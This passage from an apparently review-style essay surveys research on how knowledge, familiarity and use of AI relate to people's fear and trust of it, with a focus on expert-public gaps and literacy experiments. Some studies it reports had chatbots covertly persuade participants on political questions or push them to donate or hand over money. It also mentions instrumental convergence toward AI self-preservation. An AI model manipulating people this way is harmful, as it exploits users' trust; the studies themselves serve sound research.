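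In the aircraft experiment, knowledge and exposure may have worked in opposite directions. People with the most knowledge changed their answers less often than people with the least (16 percent versus 22), while people with the most exposure to AI changed theirs slightly more often than people with the least (22 percent versus 19). But Horowitz and Kahn fitted a separate model for each measure, so we don't know whether either difference would remain with all three measures in one model.

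### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Each person completed ten rounds, so the paper's tables list 2,360 and 7,020 observations.

The cadets scored higher on all three parts of the index, which Kahn and colleagues now weighted equally. The gap was widest for knowledge, where the cadets averaged .53 and the civilians .27. The cadets were also less prone to automation bias. When an algorithm gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, the civilians switched to its answer about 18 percent of the time and the cadets about 8 percent. These figures adjust for differences in age, sex, practice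 results, background in AI and attitudes to it.

In the model that produced those figures, being a cadet went with about 60 percent lower odds of following wrong advice, while the index of AI background made no reliable difference. The data therefore don't support crediting the cadets' knowledge of AI. Other differences may explain the result, since the cadets had military training, came from one country instead of nine, and answered three years later, after chatbots had become common. They were also much better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent, and the model's adjustment for this may not fully remove the advantage. The model also didn't allow for a curved relationship with AI background, so it would have missed the pattern in the original experiment.

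Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the algorithm at nearly the same rate, about 45 percent, and interpret this as aversion to algorithms. But their analysis seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the person's first answer. If so, someone who was right and kept her answer after the algorithm confirmed it would count as having rejected good advice. People received algorithmic advice in about 45 percent of rounds, so the five easier rounds should have produced about 1,580 rounds with such advice for the civilians and 520 for the cadets. The analysis includes about the same numbers, 1,592 and 516.

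The two groups' opinions of AI are more informative. Each participant responded to seven statements, and Kahn and colleagues subtracted the percentage who disagreed from the percentage who agreed. Cadets were less inclined than civilians to think AI is sinister (−33 versus 7) but more worried that it is dangerous (36 versus 16). They were also less inclined to think it is more accurate than humans (−7 versus 27), although more of them found it exciting.

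When Kahn and colleagues combined the seven answers into one measure of trust, the cadets averaged .61 and the civilians .59. Someone who saw only those averages would think the two groups had nearly the same view of AI.

### Surveys with part of the comparison

Two recent surveys measured people's factual knowledge of AI but not how well they felt they understood it, so the results don't allow a direct comparison of the two. They still show how knowledge relates to perceived danger and trust when researchers also measure some form of contact with AI.

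Sabus, Thurman and Thäsler-Kordonouri (2025), in *Is Fear Born of Ignorance?*, surveyed 1,004 British journalists in the autumn of 2024. The journalists took a six-question test about AI and said how far their newsroom had integrated AI. They also rated how much they saw AI as an opportunity for journalism and, separately, as a threat. On average, they rated the threat higher (3.8 out of 5) than the opportunity (2.7).

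Journalists with higher test scores saw more opportunity in AI (.165), but about as much threat as those with lower scores. Those who said their newsroom used AI more saw more opportunity (.316) and less threat (−.159). Ignorance therefore doesn't seem to be the source of journalists' fear. A reporter may worry that her editor will need fewer reporters precisely because she understands how a language model summarizes a court judgment.

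The newsroom measure is each journalist's report of how far their newsroom has integrated AI. It doesn't measure felt familiarity, or even personal use, since a journalist can work in a newsroom that uses a lot of AI without using any. Enthusiasts may also be more likely to notice how much AI their colleagues use. The main analyses include only 645 of the 1,004 journalists, probably because many didn't know how far their newsroom had integrated AI. Those who didn't know may well have been the least familiar with it.

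The Danish survey by Agergaard and colleagues asked about trust in generative AI instead of danger. In 2024, 514 adults answered nine factual questions about AI, rated several aspects of their trust, and said which tools they had used. The researchers then looked for pairs of answers that were still associated after they controlled for 27 other variables.

Experience with AI tools had no such link with trust. This is surprising because in the American polls, frequent users of AI trusted its information far more than non-users did. One reason may be that the method drops weak links. By a rough calculation, with 514 people it would usually discard a correlation weaker than about .11, including one as small as the knowledge effect in the invented example. Many Danes also had little experience to report, since only 48 percent had ever used ChatGPT.

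Knowledge of different facts was linked to different kinds of trust. People who considered generative AI reliable were more likely to believe, wrongly, that it draws only on trustworthy sources, while those who felt that it welcomed their questions were more likely to know that it takes the earlier conversation into account. A total knowledge score would have combined an item linked to lower trust with one linked to higher trust. But the first link partly reflects overlap between the two measures, because believing that a chatbot uses only good sources is close to believing that it is reliable.

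### Where the results conflict

In the Tübingen follow-up, factual knowledge was linked to lower perceived risk. In the Chinese surveys it was linked to slightly more negative attitudes, and the survey of journalists found no link with perceived threat. These studies used different tests and asked about different dangers, so each result may be correct for the people studied. Together, though, they rule out any simple claim that factual knowledge makes people less worried about AI.

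The results for felt familiarity conflict somewhat less. People who felt more familiar with AI perceived less risk in Tübingen and had less negative attitudes in one of the two Chinese surveys, and none of these studies found that they were more afraid of AI. However, the Dutch healthcare survey described earlier found that they were slightly more afraid, and in the American survey on energy, people who felt well informed were more concerned about most of the dangers.

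The studies' results differ most on receptivity. People who knew more were more receptive in Potinteu's study and usually less receptive in the work of Tully and colleagues, while knowledge and receptivity were unrelated in the Chinese surveys. Felt familiarity has by far the strongest relationship with receptivity in any of these studies, but that result comes from one research team and concerns only medical AI.

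Only the German and Chinese research teams are known to have used both a knowledge test and a self-rating to predict how people judge AI's dangers. None of the studies that clearly did so used a nationally representative sample. The published correlations that let us separate the two effects come from 716 people, and reliably detecting a small effect of knowledge would take about 950.

| Study | People | Measures | Danger | Trust or receptivity |
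|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said and colleagues, follow-up | 750 laypeople, students and experts | Knowledge of AI; self-rated knowledge | Both go with lower perceived risk of medical AI | Not an outcome |
| Potinteu | 450 people | Knowledge of AI; familiarity; trust | Used as a predictor | Knowledge goes with more willingness to use AI, beyond trust and familiarity |
| Wang and colleagues, first survey | 328 people in China | Three-question test; self-rating | Knowledge: more negative attitudes. Self-rating: no link | Self-rating goes with much more willingness to use medical AI; knowledge has no link |
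| Wang and colleagues, second survey | 388 people in China | Same | Knowledge: no reliable link. Self-rating: less negative attitudes | Same as in the first survey |
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults in nine countries | Two-question test; exposure; experience; no self-rated understanding | Not an outcome | Reliance on AI advice rises and then falls with each measure |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 young civilians | Same, combined with equal weights | Cadets find AI less sinister but more dangerous | Cadets follow wrong advice less often; the index doesn't explain why |
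| Sabus and colleagues | 1,004 British journalists | Six-question test; AI in the newsroom; no self-rating | Knowledge: no link. AI in the newsroom: less threat | Both go with seeing more opportunity |
| Agergaard and colleagues | 514 Danish adults | Nine factual questions; tools used; no self-rating | Not an outcome in the analysis | Some facts go with more trust and others with less; tool use has no detectable link |

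## Can knowledge settle the matter when experts disagree about the danger?

Scientists largely agree that vaccines and GM foods are safe, so when laypeople think these are very dangerous, researchers can treat the belief as a mistake and ask whether ignorance explains it. Experts have no comparable agreement about how dangerous AI is, so a low score on a test of AI knowledge doesn't show that someone worries about AI too much or too little.

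Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity, such as extinction, vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures from zero (Yann LeCun), through about 50 percent (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano), to almost 100 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). These people are well known partly for their strong views, and the figures come from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. But less famous researchers disagree too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers in which roughly 40 percent saw more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome.

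As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, nobody has a standard method for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe, and small differences in judgment can add up. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong in turn. An expert who gives each a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, puts the total risk at about 6 percent. One who gives each an 80 percent chance puts it at about 41 percent.

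Waiting may not settle the question either. Suppose Marta puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5 percent and Colin puts it at 40 percent. If none happens by then, the evidence favors Marta's estimate over Colin's by a factor of only about 1.6, because she gave that outcome a 95 percent chance and he gave it 60 percent.

Some opinions are still more reasonable than others. When experts disagree this much, a layperson who feels certain either way is probably too confident. If felt familiarity strengthens people's views, as some research on GM food suggests, it could make people on either side surer about AI than the evidence justifies.

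### How experts and the public differ

Although experts disagree with one another, they are on average more favorable to AI than the public. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. The researchers wrote 71 short scenarios, for example that AI "creates many jobs" or "considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated a random 15 of them on how likely each was within ten years, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall. On average, the experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did, and felt more positive about them.

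The two groups also weighed risks and benefits differently. Benefits counted about three times as much as risks in the experts' overall ratings, but only about twice as much in the public's. The groups could therefore agree on a scenario's risks and benefits and still disagree about whether they want it. If both rated a scenario 2 for benefit and 5 for risk, the experts' weights would make the benefit worth 6 against a risk of 5, and their overall rating would be favorable. The public's weights would make the benefit worth only 4, and their overall rating would be unfavorable.

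In *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, Petrova (2026) reports that experts, mainly from Germany and the Netherlands, thought a total loss of human control very unlikely, while the public was deeply concerned about it. But both groups saw serious danger in criminals misusing AI, and both liked the idea of AI making medical diagnoses. Disagreement is therefore a bigger problem for some of AI's dangers than for others.

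The experts' ratings also varied more from one scenario to the next, which Petrova takes as a sign of a more differentiated view. Some of this variation is probably chance, because averages based on fewer people vary more. Each person rated 15 scenarios, so each scenario had ratings from about 25 experts and about 235 members of the public. The data are also from early 2023, although the published version of the study, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared only in April 2026.

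McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in a larger American comparison for Pew Research Center, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts between August and October 2024. They identified the experts from lists of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, including some on policy and ethics.

| View | Percent of experts | Percent of US adults |
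|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 56 | 17 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47 | 11 |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76 | 24 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39 | 64 |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37 | 57 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70 | 66 |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55 | 55 |

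The experts were as worried as the public about inaccuracy and bias, faults that AI systems already had. The groups differed most in their general outlook and in what they expected AI to do for them personally. But the experts were more pessimistic about jobs for truck drivers, with 62 percent expecting AI to reduce their number, compared with 33 percent of the public.

The experts' answers are two years old, and their views may have changed as AI has improved. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026 still relied on those answers, as Rossi (2026) shows in *When experts and the public see AI differently*. American opinion of AI was still more negative than positive in October 2026, at 42 on a scale from 0 to 100 (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*).

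### What might explain the gap

Both studies defined experts by their work and did not test anyone's knowledge. People who work on AI differ from the public in many ways besides what they know, so the studies can't show that experts are more positive because they know more.

Among the American experts, 63 percent of men but only 36 percent of women expected AI to be good for the country. The overall figure was 56 percent, which implies that about three quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50 percent, and the gap with the public would have been about 33 points instead of 39. Nothing in the survey suggests that the women knew less about AI, so something other than knowledge must divide experts too.

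Self-selection probably matters as well. People who find AI exciting are more likely to study it, as we saw with the students in AI fields, and those who think it is harmful may switch to another subject.

Financial interest is harder to separate from other influences on experts' views. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. A salary may make people think better of their employer's industry, but people who distrust AI companies may refuse to work for them. Employees may also have seen careful safety work that outsiders haven't.

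Experts and the public can also give different answers without either being wrong. An AI researcher who expects to benefit personally from AI and a cashier who expects to be harmed by it may both be right. Brauner and colleagues likewise based their risk measure on danger to the respondent. Some of the gap may reflect who stands to gain from AI, which a course on how AI works would not change.

### Experts who know the arguments for concern

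Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics, and found that one kind of familiarity went with greater concern. Respondents rated how well they knew four machine learning terms, such as "Markov random fields", and four terms from AI safety research. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation.

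Of the respondents, 63 percent had never heard of this idea or had only heard of it, and 21 percent knew it at least fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it at all.) Those who knew it better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, with a correlation of −.23. Similarly, 15 percent of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

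The most concerned respondents were, however, slightly less familiar with machine learning itself. Knowledge may therefore seem to increase concern if a test of "AI knowledge" covers instrumental convergence, but to reduce it if the test covers Markov random fields. Whoever writes the test would have to decide which kind of knowledge matters more for judging the danger, and experts disagree about that too.

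These ratings measure felt familiarity, because nobody tested whether respondents could explain the terms. People should know fairly well whether they have heard of something, so this is less of a problem than usual. A bigger problem is that people already worried about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through the AI safety fellowship that funded the survey.

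A few people may also account for much of the correlation. The safety researchers' published average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. When asked to rate on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than the other respondents, then by a rough calculation this alone would produce a correlation of about −.16, even with no relationship between familiarity and concern within each group.

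Field suggests that skepticism about AI's dangers may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* goes further and cites the survey as showing that exposure to these ideas partly explains why experts disagree. The survey can't show this. When respondents read short texts about AI, including some that argued for concern, their opinions moved slightly toward concern, but too little to distinguish from chance.

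Someone can also know an argument without knowing whether it is sound. Theologians can explain the arguments for God's existence better than most people, and they are more likely to believe in God, but an atheist needn't take this as evidence that God exists. Similarly, someone familiar with instrumental convergence has met a reason to fear AI, but that reason has to be judged on its merits. Still, the survey shows that some experts who dismiss the danger have not considered a leading argument for it.

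Experts also don't divide neatly into the worried and the unworried. In the survey, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20 percent must therefore have agreed with both statements, which are consistent because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

### The same present, different futures

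People can also agree about what AI does today and still disagree about what it will do. In August 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, asked US adults and its own staff mostly the same questions. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91 percent of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*).

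Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, explains that the survey asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The adults came from an opt-in online panel. Depending on the question, 12 to 21 percent of them answered "don't know", and the researchers left these answers out of the published figures. The published share of adults who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 was 39 percent. If the rate of "don't know" answers to that question was typical, only about a third of all the adults asked said they expected this. When the polling company repeated the question in September, the published figure rose to 44 percent.

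These groups would have scored nearly the same on a test of what AI can do now, but their forecasts were 52 points apart. A forecast also depends on how fast someone expects AI to improve, and two people with the same test score can disagree widely about that.

The staff may still have had relevant evidence that the public lacked. Among people who used AI at work, 59 percent of staff and 26 percent of US adults said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Someone who sees this has reason to expect rapid change. But few workplaces are like Anthropic, so staff could also overestimate how fast change will come elsewhere.

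The staff are not neutral experts either. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a company, now publicly traded, that built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful have more reason to join such a company, and employees who own shares may gain if AI does become that powerful. Both factors could bias their forecast, though it could still be right.

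People can expect a lot from AI and still fear its effects. Sacher and colleagues found that, among both staff and US workers, those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

### Facts, forecasts and values

Surveys often combine three kinds of question, and separating them makes these results easier to understand. The first kind concerns what AI systems do now or what has already happened. For example, anyone with access to court records can check whether a lawyer cited a court case that a chatbot invented. Factual knowledge can settle questions like this, and a person who gets them wrong is mistaken whatever they think of AI.

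A claim that AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 is a forecast. Facts improve forecasts more when the future case closely resembles past ones. If a chatbot gave the wrong dose in 3 of every 100 tests last month, it will probably make mistakes at a similar rate next month, as long as nobody changes it. There is no comparable record for estimating the risk that AI causes human extinction. Factual knowledge should therefore improve people's judgments of recurring harms more than their judgments of unprecedented ones.

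Whether someone wants AI involved in their own work is partly a question of values. In November and December 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans. According to oracore.dev's *Anthropic’s survey turns AI anxiety into policy*, 75 percent judged AI at least as good as humans at research. Yet nearly half wanted no AI in their own work, even for tasks at which people rated it highly. A historian may accept that AI would search the archives faster and still want to do it herself because she enjoys it or thinks a historian should, and no fact about the software would show that she is wrong.

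Many answers mix values with forecasts. Some people who want no AI in their work may fear that it will replace them. In the same survey, 64 percent worried that AI would eliminate jobs, and The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that this worry was more common among people with more education. We would expect the opposite if ignorance were the main source of the worry, though education is not the same as knowledge of AI.

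Risk perception combines a forecast with a value judgment. The test that Tully and colleagues used could therefore show that calmer people knew more about AI, but not that their view of the risk was more accurate.

### Beliefs that are plainly false

Defenders of public education about AI can fairly reply that some people are afraid, or unafraid, because they have their facts wrong. For example, a man might avoid his local hospital because he believes that AI already performs all its operations without a surgeon. He would be wrong about what the hospital does today, even though AI's future is uncertain. If he had no other reason to stay away, learning the truth should end his fear.

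Such beliefs can also make people too calm. This may be true of the Danes who wrongly thought that generative AI uses only trustworthy sources, and correcting that belief might well make them more cautious.

It is less clear how much of the public's concern rests on errors like these. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2022 Ipsos survey, which found that people often lack a detailed understanding of what AI can and can't do, and a 2023 Pew survey, in which few Americans could reliably recognize everyday uses of AI. These results show widespread ignorance, but failing to notice that a shopping website uses AI need not make a person fear AI any more or less. Correcting mistaken reasons for fear would also leave any well-founded ones in place.

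Researchers also have to be careful about which beliefs they call false. In the same review, Brauner and colleagues discuss the public's fears and inflated expectations about artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), which they describe as "largely speculative and fictional as of today". That was a reasonable description of the systems available in 2024, but it doesn't make expecting such AI later an error. A quiz that counted high expectations of future AI as misconceptions would wrongly classify most of Anthropic's staff as ignorant about AI. To learn whether false beliefs drive fear, researchers should score only beliefs about what AI systems do now and what has already happened, and record forecasts separately.

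## What do teaching, hands-on use and public debate change?

Surveys can show that people who know more about a technology fear it less, but not that teaching people about it would reduce their fear. To test that, researchers have to change what people know, how well they feel they understand the technology, or how much they use it, and compare those people with a similar group. Few such experiments on AI have measured how dangerous people think it is, so some of the most useful evidence still comes from studies of GM food.

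### Lessons on GM food

McPhetres and colleagues tested the deficit model by randomly assigning 231 American undergraduates to three weekly online lessons on either genetic modification (GM) or nutrition. The GM lessons explained genes, DNA and how scientists modify them. They made no claim about whether GM food is safe and encouraged students to make up their own minds. Students took a 14-question quiz about GM food and rated their attitudes to it in the week before the lessons and again in the week after.

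| Average | GM lessons | Nutrition lessons | Extra change from GM lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 14 | 4.77 to 6.32 | 4.48 to 5.20 | 0.83 |
| Perceived risk | 3.67 to 3.07 | 3.64 to 3.52 | −0.48 |
| Favorable attitude | 4.60 to 5.06 | 4.52 to 4.55 | 0.43 |

This supports the prediction that facts calm people, but the change in attitudes is puzzlingly large. The GM lessons raised knowledge scores by less than one correct answer, or about a third of a standard deviation. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, people who scored one standard deviation higher on knowledge of GM food had attitudes 0.22 standard deviations more favorable, other things equal. At that rate, the lessons should have improved attitudes by about 0.07 standard deviations, but they improved them by about 0.35.

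Something other than the facts in the quiz may therefore have caused most of the effect. Three weeks of calm attention to GM food may have made it feel more familiar, as the psychometric account would predict. Some students may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. A test of automatic associations, which is harder to fake, found no change in either group. The main analysis includes only 160 of the 231 students, and we don't know whether the effect lasted longer than a week.

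In earlier experiments, messages that described GM food as low in risk or listed its benefits made opinions more polarized. McPhetres and colleagues think their lessons worked better because the lessons weren't meant to persuade. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't compare neutral lessons with persuasive ones.

### Lessons on AI

Fewer experiments have taught people about AI, and most have measured trust instead of fear. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a game in which the player acts as a language model in training. The player predicts the next word, imitates sample answers and picks the responses that people prefer. About half of the 274 US adults in the study played the game, and the rest watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

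Players then rated their own AI abilities 0.58 standard deviations higher than viewers did on a short version of MAILS. Fan and colleagues report this as an improvement in AI literacy, but the scale measures felt familiarity, so the game may have raised people's confidence more than their knowledge. Trust in AI, rated from 1 to 7, fell from 5.13 to 4.70 among players and from 4.91 to 4.54 among viewers, who were the comparison group. Because trust fell in both groups, the drop among players does not show that learning how AI works reduces trust in it.

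After the game, an AI agent tried to persuade participants to donate to a charity, hand over money for no stated reason or book a particular hotel. Players had 42 percent lower odds of being persuaded than non-players. But they were also less likely to donate to the charity, so the game may have made them more resistant to persuasion in general without making them better at judging it.

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 US adults sample health conversations with a chatbot. For 116 of them, the only warning was the usual line that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 first read a series of cards about chatbot failures, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad answer. Trust in chatbots for health information averaged 3.13 out of 5 with the usual line and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about risks specific to health reduced trust more than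 cards about general risks. Adding an explanation of how language models produce such errors made no reliable difference.

The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Many participants wrote that they should check important information, but few said what they would check or how.

This experiment also measured factual knowledge and felt familiarity separately. Factual knowledge made a difference to how people responded to a warning, but felt familiarity made no detectable difference. Among people who saw only the usual line, those who knew least trusted chatbots most and were surest that they knew when to rely on them. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the cards lowered trust by about 0.7 points among people who got both knowledge questions wrong, but only 0.1 among those who got both right. Confidence about when to rely on a chatbot fell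 by about 0.6 in the first group and rose by about 0.3 in the second.

A two-question test is a crude measure of knowledge, and these comparisons were exploratory. Zhou and colleagues call the fall in trust a correction, but they didn't measure whether people became better at telling good answers from bad ones. Even well-informed people may trust chatbots too much or too little.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a one-paragraph warning can make people more cautious without making them distrust AI in general. In two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans, a chatbot tried to change participants' views on political questions. Some participants first read a warning that developers or users can instruct a chatbot to persuade, and that it may then present evidence selectively.

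The warning reduced the change in people's views by about half, or roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no further difference. Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. The chatbot always had a hidden aim in these experiments, so we can't tell whether the warning would also make people resist a chatbot that gave them balanced information.

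Trust can also fall while people's general view of AI improves. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) reports that among 12 people who attended a two-day workshop, average trust in chatbots' advice fell from 3.33 to 2.92 out of 5, while attitude to AI rose from 3.23 to 3.59. With so few people and no comparison group, this is only an illustration, but measuring just one of the two would have made the workshop look like either a success or a failure.

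### When the same information divides people

Information can also move people in opposite directions, which an average may not show. In 2009, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues published an experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. Most Americans knew little about nanotechnology, but polls had found that those who said they knew more saw more benefit in it. Some commentators expected support to grow as the public became familiar with it.

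Kahan and colleagues gave some participants a short, balanced account of nanotechnology's possible benefits and risks. Values made little difference to opinion among people who hadn't read it, but among those who had, people with individualist and hierarchical values were much more favorable to nanotechnology than people with egalitarian and communitarian ones. The researchers concluded that people who already like technology are more likely to read about it. That would explain why people familiar with nanotechnology are more favorable to it in polls, even if familiarity doesn't change anyone's opinion for the better.

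Information about AI does not always divide people in this way. In February 2023, researchers hired more than 1,500 American online workers to classify experts' comments. Some read comments about AI's benefits, some about its harms, and others about fashion. Several days later, the workers took a survey that seemed to come from a different employer. Among those who had read about AI, support for using it in public policy had shifted in the direction of the comments, even when these contradicted their earlier views. AI was not yet a partisan issue in 2023, so the result might be different now.

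Another approach is to tell people what experts think instead of teaching them the science. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, Kerr and Wilson (2018) studied 696 psychology students in New Zealand, some of whom read a sentence about how many scientists agree on an issue while others did not. Students told that 97 percent of food scientists consider GM food safe to eat raised their estimate of that share from 57 to 87 percent. They also agreed more strongly that GM food is safe, averaging 4.37 out of 7 compared with 4.02 in the control group.

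The same kind of message about climate change raised students' estimates of scientific agreement from 79 to 92 percent but didn't change their own beliefs. Those beliefs may have had less room to change because most of the students already accepted that humans are causing climate change. A message that put the agreement at only 63 percent lowered their estimates to 67 percent but didn't change their beliefs either.

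Kerr and Wilson chose 97 percent for GM food to match the climate message, and they acknowledge that it probably wasn't accurate. Researchers can explain this to participants afterwards, but a public campaign could not honestly use such a figure. An honest message about the danger of AI catastrophe would have to report that experts disagree. Judging by the students who read the 63 percent message, such a message might teach people what experts think without changing how worried they are.

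### Discovering the limits of one's understanding

If felt familiarity makes people's views more extreme, reducing it should make them more moderate. In 2013, Fernbach and colleagues tested this with American political issues, such as carbon emissions trading. They asked people to rate how well they understood each policy, explain step by step how it would work, and then rate their understanding again. Ratings fell, and positions became more moderate. People who instead listed reasons for their position did not become more moderate.

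The second part of this result has not replicated well. In 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three replications with about 1,050 participants in total. As in the original study, trying to explain a policy made people rate their understanding lower, but it didn't make their positions more moderate.

A teacher can still use the exercise to reduce overconfidence. If Colin tries to explain how his chatbot turns a request into a finished listing, he may realize that he can't say where the words come from. This might make him more willing to learn and less quick to assume that the chatbot looked up the facts. But the replications give little reason to expect the exercise to change how afraid he is of AI.

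### Giving people AI to use

Users of AI are less pessimistic about it than non-users, but people who like AI are also more likely to use it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) avoided this problem with an experiment in *Rage Against the Machine?*. In July 2023, they gave 1,041 working-age adults in the UK three tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute at work. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the other half not to.

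People who used ChatGPT were less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it, and more likely to think it would benefit them and society. They were no more worried about their jobs, although the researchers had predicted that they would be, and that they would become more negative about AI. These results are the best evidence that using AI can itself make people less afraid of it.

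However, everyone in the experiment already had a ChatGPT account, so it left out people who had avoided the technology. It also measured opinions straight after participants had spent about half an hour using AI for tasks that suited it. Participants who used ChatGPT also became more supportive of progressive social policies. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these participants expected to benefit from AI themselves but worried about people who would not.

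A shorter experience may have less effect. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues randomly assigned some of their 220 participants to have a short conversation with a chatbot in April 2023. The conversation affected people's narrower feelings but not their view of AI as a whole. However, with this sample size, the researchers had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.38 standard deviations or more, so they could have missed a modest change.

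The experiment with online workers also tested the effect of being subject to AI's decisions, rather than using it as a tool. The researchers varied whether an algorithm or a person appeared to hire the workers and assign their tasks. Being managed by an algorithm changed how people worked, but it didn't change their support for using AI in public policy.

Longer use may change people's feelings more than their judgments. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to talk to a chatbot about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others used AI as usual. In the first group, attachment to AI rose by about 33 percentage points and the sense that AI is empathetic by about 26. A person could easily come to trust a chatbot this way without learning anything about how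 reliable it is.

Outside the laboratory, the results are mixed. *The impact of AI integration in project preparation in education course* reports that anxiety about AI among 34 trainee teachers barely changed during a course in which they used it (3.69 before and 3.74 after). *ChatGPT Use Reduces Uncertainty on Healthcare AI* describes surveys of the same people before and after ChatGPT's release. Those who had tried it were less likely to answer "don't know", and the undecided among them were more likely to come to see mainly benefits. But the population as a whole became more cautious. People also chose whether to use ChatGPT, so the users may have been more open to AI from the start.

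### Public debates

In most of these experiments, researchers decided what people would learn, whereas participants in a public debate can ask about whatever matters to them, which may lead to a different result. In the summer of 2003, the British government sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?" before deciding whether to allow commercial genetically modified (GM) crops. It included hundreds of local meetings and drew nearly 37,000 completed questionnaires, most of them expressing opposition to the crops.

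People who attend meetings about GM crops tend to have strong views already, so the organizers also recruited 77 people with no particular involvement in the issue. They met in small groups, spent two weeks finding out more, and met again. They became more willing to accept some benefits, such as medical uses, but their overall doubts about GM grew. The organizers concluded that people's attitudes harden as they engage with the subject.

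A study of seventy-seven people without a comparison group can't establish that, and independent evaluators who surveyed the wider public found much more ambivalence than the questionnaires had suggested. The American students learned how scientists modify a plant, while the British participants could also ask who would profit from the crops, who would be liable for any damage, and whether they could believe official reassurances. Only a few years earlier, ministers had been forced to admit that beef they had called safe was probably linked to a fatal brain disease. Someone can accept everything in a lesson on DNA and still think these are good reasons to object.

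The content of a public event on AI probably matters just as much. The audience at the event on existential risk mentioned earlier became more worried. A talk about AI in medical research might have made them less worried.

Citizens' juries and assemblies try to avoid self-selection by recruiting a cross-section of the public. In 2019, two juries with 36 members in total met for five days in Coventry and Manchester. They considered whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions, if it can't be both. They preferred accuracy for medical decisions, such as diagnosing a stroke, but thought explanations were at least as important for decisions about job applicants and offenders.

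Later events have been larger. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University brought together more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots. Most participants in each country found it acceptable for chatbots to behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to AI. In 2024, 60 Belgians chosen by lot spent three weekends drawing up advice on AI for European leaders. These events provide more evidence about the conditions on which people would accept AI than about whether learning reduces their fear. Those conditions may be more useful to governments that have to write rules.

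### Acceptance, accuracy or influence

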